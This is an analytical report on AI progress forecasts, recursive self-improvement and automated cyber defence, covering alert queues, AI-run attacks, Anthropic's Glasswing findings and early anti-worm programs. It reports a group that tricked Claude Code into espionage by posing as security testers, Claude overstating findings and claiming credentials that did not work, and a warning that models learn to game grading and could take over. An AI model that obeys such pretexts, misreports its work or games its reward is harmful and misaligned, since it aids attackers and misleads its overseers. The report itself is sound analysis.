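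In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue against extending METR's trend line at all. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. His OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

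A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If it stays constant, it delays every date in the table by less than two years at the 131-day rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents can handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, METR's trend line is too steep for real work, and the delay will keep growing. Five months is a short period to base this conclusion on, especially as success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

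### When AI speeds up AI research

The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. It might shrink, because AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, and better systems would help produce their successors sooner. People call this recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR observe that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people.

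The strength of the feedback matters more than the label. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 6 months, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 2.9 months and so on, and the total is a geometric series:

$$6+6(0.7)+6(0.7)^2+\dots=\frac{6}{1-0.7}=20\text{ months}$$

However many doublings there are, they all finish within 20 months. The first five take less than 17 months and multiply capability by 32. The first ten take a little over 19 months and multiply it by about 1,000. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the pattern must break before month 20, but we can't tell from the series how much progress comes first. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 13 years, and the total time grows without limit as more are added.

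What decides whether the ratio is above or below 1? 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts it as a question: if research effort on algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, does the quality of the algorithms at least double? A simple model shows why that is the threshold. Let $A$ be the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that the number of digital researchers a company can run rises in proportion to it. Then

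$$\text{growth rate of }A\;\propto\;A^{\,a-b}$$

where $a$ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and $b$ how much harder each further improvement becomes. Every doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{a-b}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long. When $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.5, that ratio is about 0.7, as in the example. When $b$ is larger, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research leave room for either outcome, with a good chance that the feedback is strong enough.

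The model assumes that digital researchers can work without interruption, but they may all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) say this depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which is how well one can replace the other. If the elasticity is high, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one. If it is low, the supply of chips limits progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Cunningham's note adds other reasons an acceleration might stall, such as a shortage of data, or AI that becomes excellent at AI research and little else. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

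Weak feedback would be hard to detect in its early stages. If each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the one before, the first three take 6, 5.7 and 5.4 months, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. A visible acceleration proves little by itself, since a company can also speed up by spending more. Finding out how much of a company's progress comes from AI requires looking inside the company.

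### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The public case that AI progress is accelerating rests mainly on an index that combines benchmark scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the central result, that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true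 figure were 1.3 or 3. The acceleration was clearer when unreleased models were included. An earlier estimate in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Employees said that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster employees do not make a company faster by the same factor. If half of a project consists of waiting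 for experiments, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. Anthropic was similarly cautious about an earlier figure of its own, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, which its *When AI builds itself* says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

There are other explanations for at least some of the speed-up. METR thought that causes besides AI had played a large part in late 2025, and that growth in the baseline period might have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. That is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. The index contains tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other tasks. Describing progress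 as "twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index represents an equal amount of progress, which nobody has established.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that a public roadmap would increase the risks METR worries about. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown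 calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team.

METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. The study is good evidence that AI now speeds up research at one company. It is much weaker evidence on whether each doubling will take less time than the last, because one comparison of two periods cannot show how the ratio will change.

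### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Five days later, the AI Futures Project used METR's estimates to revise its own forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. One can reproduce this figure from METR's two numbers. A pace of 2 is an increase of 1, and adding only 80% of that increase gives 1.8. But speed-ups from different causes multiply, so it makes more sense to take 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. If we start from the index's 1.9 instead, the additive method gives 1.72 and the multiplicative method gives 1.67. With the multiplicative method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.4, so the second digit of 1.7 means little.

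The group's main forecast concerns the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to the best human researchers working without AI. It tried several methods:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI has improved at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
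| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing benefit of each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Feedback, if software improvements alone can sustain it | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

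After weighing these, all the update's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

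The methods give fairly similar dates, but they are far from independent. Most draw on data from Anthropic, and several depend on the past year's acceleration being real and lasting. If METR has overestimated that acceleration, most of the dates will be too early.

These forecasts are also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. A simpler model from the August update assumes that the "uplift" AI gives programmers, minus 1, grows exponentially, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. If the current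 uplift is really 1.2, a five-month doubling time would put it in mid-2029.

The group's own full model had not predicted the acceleration, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach strong conclusions. They kept the model and discarded the runs that did not match METR's figure, which is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. But the surprise is also evidence against the structure. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model, and a rival model would have given the speed-up a 20% chance. Bayes' rule would then cut that confidence to about 64%. For this reason, the February 2027 date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations, even though it comes from the most elaborate method.

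The surprise at least shows that the group publicly revises its views in both directions. In August it judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November it thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His timetable is similar to the AI Futures Project's, but he was describing a risk, which he did not quantify, while the project was predicting a date. AI could not take over by late 2029 unless it could defeat people's defences by then, so the warning implies very capable machines within a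 few years. A takeover would also pre-empt Geer's prediction, since people would no longer decide what to delegate.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Anthropic's experience may not be typical. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

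The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Things may have changed in a few weeks, but the range of meanings that Whitfill and Cunningham describe suggests a simpler way to reconcile the two views. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress if the problems are also getting harder. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured index, though the company chose both the index and what to publish about it.

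People within METR have also expected a slower timetable. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa built a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model, which put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. That estimate predates the year's acceleration and would probably be earlier now. But the forecast from a model of the same general type moved a long way in nine months, which is a reason for caution about the newest one.

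Other critics accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it is improving at everything. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of this gap comes from training, because companies can automatically reward a model for code that runs or a valid proof, but not for choosing a research direction whose value won't be clear for years.

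*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update on public models, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks to the test suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman AI researcher would need good judgement about which questions to pursue, so these results are a direct objection to a 2027 date for one. The objection is weaker if judgement lags behind other capabilities by only a year or two, and the published results do not show how fast judgement is improving.

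Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Their point about institutions bears more on Geer's conclusion that algorithms will be trusted to protect us than on his premise that they will surpass human intelligence. Algorithms could surpass human intelligence in a laboratory while most of the world carried on as before, but a hospital or bank has to reorganise its work, assign liability and retrain staff before it can hand over its defences.

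All the fast forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, which has become a less safe assumption. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. METR's estimate jumped based on data that ran to October, so the call had little visible effect at first.

### General superiority or superiority in defence

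A guardian algorithm needs to surpass people only at security, so the forecasts about AI researchers are only partly relevant. METR's time horizons are more relevant because its test suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and they support the idea that AI will soon handle long, well-defined security jobs.

Even so, some defensive tasks are not well defined. It is harder to score whether a repair will cause trouble later than whether it blocks a known attack, as shown by the maintainers who would reject half of the AI-written fixes. Designing tests for other AI systems is harder still. A guardian that oversees AI would have to design such tests constantly, and METR's staff found no model useful for that task.

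A guardian has to be reliable as well as capable. A researcher can use an agent that fails half the time, because its successes are useful and its failures do little harm. A guardian that handles 10,000 alerts a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. On the invented curve with an eight-hour horizon, 99% reliability extends only to jobs of about five minutes. Many protective tasks are that short, but the headline horizons still overstate what a guardian could safely do alone.

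The range of abilities a guardian needs depends on its opponents. Skill with software is enough against a program that only scans for unpatched servers. If an AI can also impersonate a finance director on the telephone, or persuade a lonely administrator to share a password, the guardian would also have to understand what people normally say to one another and why. If attackers acquire general abilities, superiority in a narrow field may no longer be enough.

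Geer's deadline of 2040 to 2045 leaves plenty of time for that broader superiority. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 could be more than a decade too early and he would still be right. The remaining doubt is whether progress will stall for a long time. In August 2026, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the automated coder, a less demanding milestone than the superhuman researcher, would not arrive until after October 2070.

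## Why attack speed and volume favour automated defence

Geer's argument also depends on harmful programs being too fast or too numerous for people to respond to. If an attack takes two minutes and a reviewer needs five, the attack succeeds even when the reviewer has nothing else to do. If the attack takes an hour, the reviewer can easily stop it, unless 30 other alerts are waiting. Hiring more reviewers would help with the backlog but not with the two-minute attack.

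### The race between attack and response

Defenders prevent harm only if they notice an attack, decide what to do and do it before the attacker finishes:

$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{decide}}+T_{\text{respond}}<T_{\text{attack}}$$

Waiting for a person's approval makes the decision take longer. Skipping approval therefore changes the outcome only when that delay would make defenders too late to stop the attack.

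The usual measure of an attacker's speed is "breakout time", which the American security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and movement to another system. Until then, defenders may have only one computer to isolate. The average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives earlier averages of 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024.

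CrowdStrike sells defensive software, so it benefits when customers worry about fast attacks. Its average also leaves out some attacks that defenders stopped, because an intruder who never reaches a second computer has no breakout time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports a similar average of 34 minutes for 2025 from ReliaQuest, another security company.

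CrowdStrike doesn't seem to have published an average breakout time for 2026. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that the company is moving away from the measure and has not settled on a replacement. CrowdStrike estimates that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500. In one attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it, and had stolen credentials 17 minutes later. In July an agent completed an entire attack on a decoy system run by Amazon in under 13 minutes.

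Defenders have had to abandon targets that once looked demanding. CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in 10 and fix it in 60. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's operations against attackers, told Columbus that this rule is "kind of dead". Done one after another, the three steps would take 71 minutes, which was faster than the average attacker in 2022 but slower than the average in 2023.

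ReliaQuest claims that defenders using AI contain an intrusion in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours by hand. The company sells such automation, but even if its figures are right, they are much stronger evidence for automating defence than for removing human approval. A defence that needs four minutes could wait another ten for a person to approve it and still contain a 34-minute attack with 20 minutes to spare. That wait would be too long against the fastest attacks, and ten minutes is realistic only if someone is awake and free to respond.

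Defenders often notice an intrusion too late for quick approval of a response to help. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders in 2025 had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) attributes much of the increase from 11 days in 2024 to spies and North Korean IT workers, who try to stay hidden for months. Saving ten minutes on approval achieves little if detection takes two weeks. The 22 seconds in that title is the median time intruders took to pass their access to a second group, which doesn't necessarily start work at once. In one case, the second group did nothing hands-on for about 70 minutes.

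Companies detect intrusions much faster than they did about 15 years ago. The median detection time was then 416 days, according to TechTarget's *News brief*, partly because companies monitored their networks less well. Some of the improvement comes from more attackers demanding ransoms, which requires them to reveal themselves.

When detection is fast, slow human response can become the main problem. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit whose volunteers look for security flaws. Columbus reports that DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding and needed another nine hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total time. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift would probably have been quicker. The 19-minute figure is also in some doubt, because DIVD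 dates the attack to 21 September, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (2026) reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September.

### How volume turns into delay

Suppose an analyst clears an average of 12 alerts an hour, or one every five minutes. If alerts arrived exactly six minutes apart and each took five minutes to handle, none would wait. In practice, alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, so a queue builds up in busy periods, and the analyst can't use quiet periods to work ahead.

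The standard model of such a queue assumes that alerts arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. If the analyst can clear $\mu$ alerts per hour, the mean time between an alert's arrival and the end of its review is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

At 9 alerts an hour, this is 20 minutes, and at 11 it is an hour. A 22% increase in alerts triples the time each one takes, even though the analyst works as fast as before.

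Individual times also vary widely around the mean. If the analyst takes alerts in the order they arrive, the chance that one takes longer than $t$ hours is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$. The table applies this formula to CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes.

| Alerts per hour | Mean time per alert | Chance of taking over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 23% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 38% |
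| 11 | 60 minutes | 62% |
| 11.5 | 120 minutes | 79% |

At 12 alerts an hour or more, the backlog grows without limit. An analyst who gets 9 alerts an hour is idle a quarter of the time and may look underused to a manager, but a one-third increase in alerts would overwhelm them.

Real alerts are harder to handle than those in the model because they come in bursts. One intruder can set off dozens within minutes, just when a quick decision matters most. Harmless activity also adds to the workload. In its report on threat hunting in the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) found that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity, and that analysts have trouble telling malicious behaviour from the expected behaviour of a company's own agents. Alerts could therefore keep increasing even if attacks did not.

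### Hiring, filtering and slowing attacks down

Organisations could keep human approval by hiring more people, but staff numbers would have to grow roughly in line with alerts, and attackers can add software faster than defenders can train people. In the queue model, adding a second analyst to share 11 alerts an hour cuts the mean time from 60 minutes to just over six, including five for the review itself. If the number of alerts then doubles to 22 an hour, the mean rises to 31 minutes. By 21 October, Columbus reports, CrowdStrike's analysts had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half. Hiring also can't shorten the five minutes that one person needs to understand one alert.

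Some organisations are nevertheless hiring on a huge scale for security work that is less urgent than stopping an intrusion. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort by Red Hat and IBM that involves 20,000 engineers. They will look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and distribute tested repairs. According to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), security reports to OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, rose from about 9 a month to 70. OpenSSL would need nearly eight times the capacity to review them as promptly as before.

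Filtering alerts with software is cheaper. If software discards half of the 11 alerts an hour, a single analyst needs only nine minutes per alert. Large security companies filter much more aggressively. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start with more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is about one notification for every 140,000 leads. About 160 leads arrive every second, so people can't read most of them.

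When a filter discards an alert, it decides without human review that nobody will respond. If the alert was real, the filter has caused a miss that no reviewer could correct. An organisation that filters heavily has therefore already delegated most of its decisions, even if a person approves every action taken on the remaining alerts.

The last option is to slow the attacker. Companies can divide a network into sections, so that an intruder who takes over one computer can't easily reach the others. DIVD had done so. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the attackers gained full control of DIVD's helpdesk system within seconds, but that the divisions in the network and the staff's response kept them from going deeper. The attackers still stole data. Such barriers lengthen $T_{\text{attack}}$ and leave more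 time for a person to decide, but they also hinder employees. A hospital can lock down its payroll system without much trouble, but doctors need to open patient records from many different wards.

### What attackers have automated

Attackers who automate also have to decide what to leave to people. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how the group tricked its programming agent, Claude Code, into taking part by pretending to be security firms testing their clients' defences. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

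People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The attackers had good reason to check, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported having credentials that did not work.

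The attackers kept a human in the loop. At those speeds, approval delayed them little. If the AI's work took ten minutes instead of four hours, a ten-minute approval would take up half of the operation, and the attackers would have the same reason as defenders to drop it. They also have less to lose from mistakes than defenders do, because the servers their programs might wrongly shut down belong to someone else.

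PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about the 80–90% figure. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out work that people did elsewhere and so overstate the AI's share. The successful intrusions are better evidence of automation than the exact percentage.

In a larger but cruder campaign between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries. That is about 15 devices a day. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) rates the attackers' skill as low to medium. They had AI write their plans and tools, but ran the operation themselves and asked for more help when they got stuck. They mostly failed against well-maintained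 systems and moved on to easier ones.

This campaign is strong evidence that AI increases the volume of attacks, but weak evidence that defenders must respond without asking a person first. The attackers got in through weak passwords on devices that their owners had left exposed to the internet without a second login check. Owners who had fixed these problems in advance did not need to react faster than the attackers. Microsoft's annual security report similarly found that none of the methods are new, although AI has cut parts of an attack from days to minutes and attackers have benefited before defenders (Coker, 2026, in *Microsoft*).

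By the middle of 2026 some attackers were letting their programs make more of the decisions. In the Argentine campaign, which reached at least 15 healthcare organisations, one AI agent chose the next task and another carried it out. The agents that attacked DIVD also chose each step, though not always well. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy", and at one point one agent interfered with its own work.

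These cases may not be typical. CrowdStrike found the Argentine campaign and three others because the attackers had left their tools exposed online, and Amazon learned about the FortiGate campaign in much the same way. More careful attackers might use AI better and leave less evidence. However, *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual report on intrusions, concludes that AI has not fundamentally changed practical defence.

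### Whether automation favours defence

Automated defenders may not be able to keep up with automated attackers. Software flaws are a good test, because both sides can use the same AI models on the same code. Both have to find a flaw, but the attacker then has to build an exploit, which is a working way to abuse it, while the defender has to repair the code and get the repair installed on every computer that runs it. If AI speeds up only the finding and exploiting of flaws, attackers gain an advantage.

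On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held back general release to try to give defenders a head start. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to secure their own software. The head start was short, since Anthropic released a safeguarded model of the same class for general use in June.

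Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. But the partners also searched much harder than before, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

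Epoch AI says that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws are serious, both of which save reviewers time. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its results.

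If a program's owner and an attacker use similar models to search for flaws, they will tend to find the same ones, so an owner who searches first can remove most of what the attacker would have found. This overlap matters because an attacker needs only one flaw. If the two searches were independent and the owner repaired 95 of 100 flaws, an attacker who found ten of the original 100 at random would still have a 42% chance of finding at least one that works.

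VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, offers some evidence of such overlap. It reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. This is good for owners who repair quickly, but for the rest it means that attackers will probably find the same flaws soon.

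Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws rather than finding them, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Those tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn noted in a news report on the results.

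Defenders also benefit somewhat from this skill, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real. Attackers benefit more, because exploiting flaws is half of their work. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. At that price, flaws once too obscure to bother with may be worth exploiting.

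So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to the company by November and knew of only two that anyone had exploited. The flaws may have been less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, as Garrity believes, or defenders may have reached them first. Such a low rate may also be normal, since VulnCheck found that attackers exploited fewer than 1% of all known flaws in 2025. Defenders could ignore nearly all flaws if they could predict which ones attackers would choose, but no one can do that reliably.

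Human reviewers are now the bottleneck in repairing flaws. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629, or about 12%. Garrity counts only 217 repairs, based on the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger.

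The backlog is growing quickly. According to company figures quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by 8 October, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. In the next 25 days the models added roughly 9,000, while reviewers checked only about 400. Anthropic has responded by sending many unreviewed findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work from paid reviewers to people who are often volunteers. Of 34 published reports about curl, VulnCheck counts 19 that the maintainers rejected, six they confirmed as minor flaws and nine they had yet to assess. The 94% confirmation rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful the reports are to maintainers.

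Companies that own their code repair flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says that business customers used one of its public models to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took an average of two weeks each to repair. By late May, some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies are faster mostly because they have the time and authority to change the code, so AI could help defenders much more if it wrote and tested repairs as well as finding flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes plans to shift support towards repairing flaws and installing the fixes.

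A software patch protects nobody until people install it, and in the meantime it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Red Hat's main operating system, told TechTarget that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Attackers move much faster. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks that CrowdStrike saw after someone published a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw came within 48 hours of publication.

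Copying the new files takes minutes. Companies spend most of the 40 days testing the update, finding a time when the system can stop and getting someone to agree to the risk. AI that finds more flaws makes this worse, because every repair adds another update to the list. To install repairs within 48 hours, many companies would have to test much faster or let software install updates before anyone has approved them.

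## Protective software that already acts without asking

Programs have found and removed other programs without a person approving each case since the early 1970s, decades before anyone could have called them intelligent. Their record gives some idea of what people will delegate to software and what happens when it makes mistakes.

### Reaper and Welchia

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American research company BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson changed it so that it sometimes copied itself instead of just moving. A bug in such a program could make it copy itself forever, so Tomlinson wrote Reaper, which moved between computers to find copies of Creeper and shut them down.

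Creeper and Reaper travelled between computers without breaking into them. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson explained that both used a system built for moving programs, which the operators of each machine had agreed to install. Creeper could have reached at most 28 computers, so Reaper could record which ones it had visited and detect when it had finished. The team ran the demonstration only a few times, and it caused no problems. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could hunt viruses across the internet, Tomlinson said he had thought about it for about 45 seconds and didn't think it was practical.

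On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began copying itself from computer to computer, without anyone's help, through a flaw in Windows. A week later, a second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. Once inside a computer, Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's repair for the flaw, and restarted the machine. Its unknown author programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

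No owner had agreed to this. To find more computers, Welchia sent test signals to huge numbers of addresses, and the traffic swamped some of the networks it was meant to help. Welchia disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps and Air Canada's check-in systems. It removed Blaster, but according to Microsoft it sometimes failed to install the repair.

Asking permission would have given the operators a chance to prevent the damage. They could have slowed the search, tried the repair on a few machines first and chosen when to restart. They would also have had someone to call when it went wrong. The lack of permission did not directly cause the damage, since the same traffic would have swamped a network whose owner had agreed.

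### IBM's digital immune system

In the 1990s IBM tried to automate the same kind of clean-up with its customers' agreement. At the time, antivirus companies employed analysts to study each new virus and write a "signature" for it, a short sequence of bytes that software could use to recognise it. Customers received new signatures in periodic updates. This worked because viruses travelled largely on floppy disks and took several months to spread around the world, about as long as the updates took to arrive.

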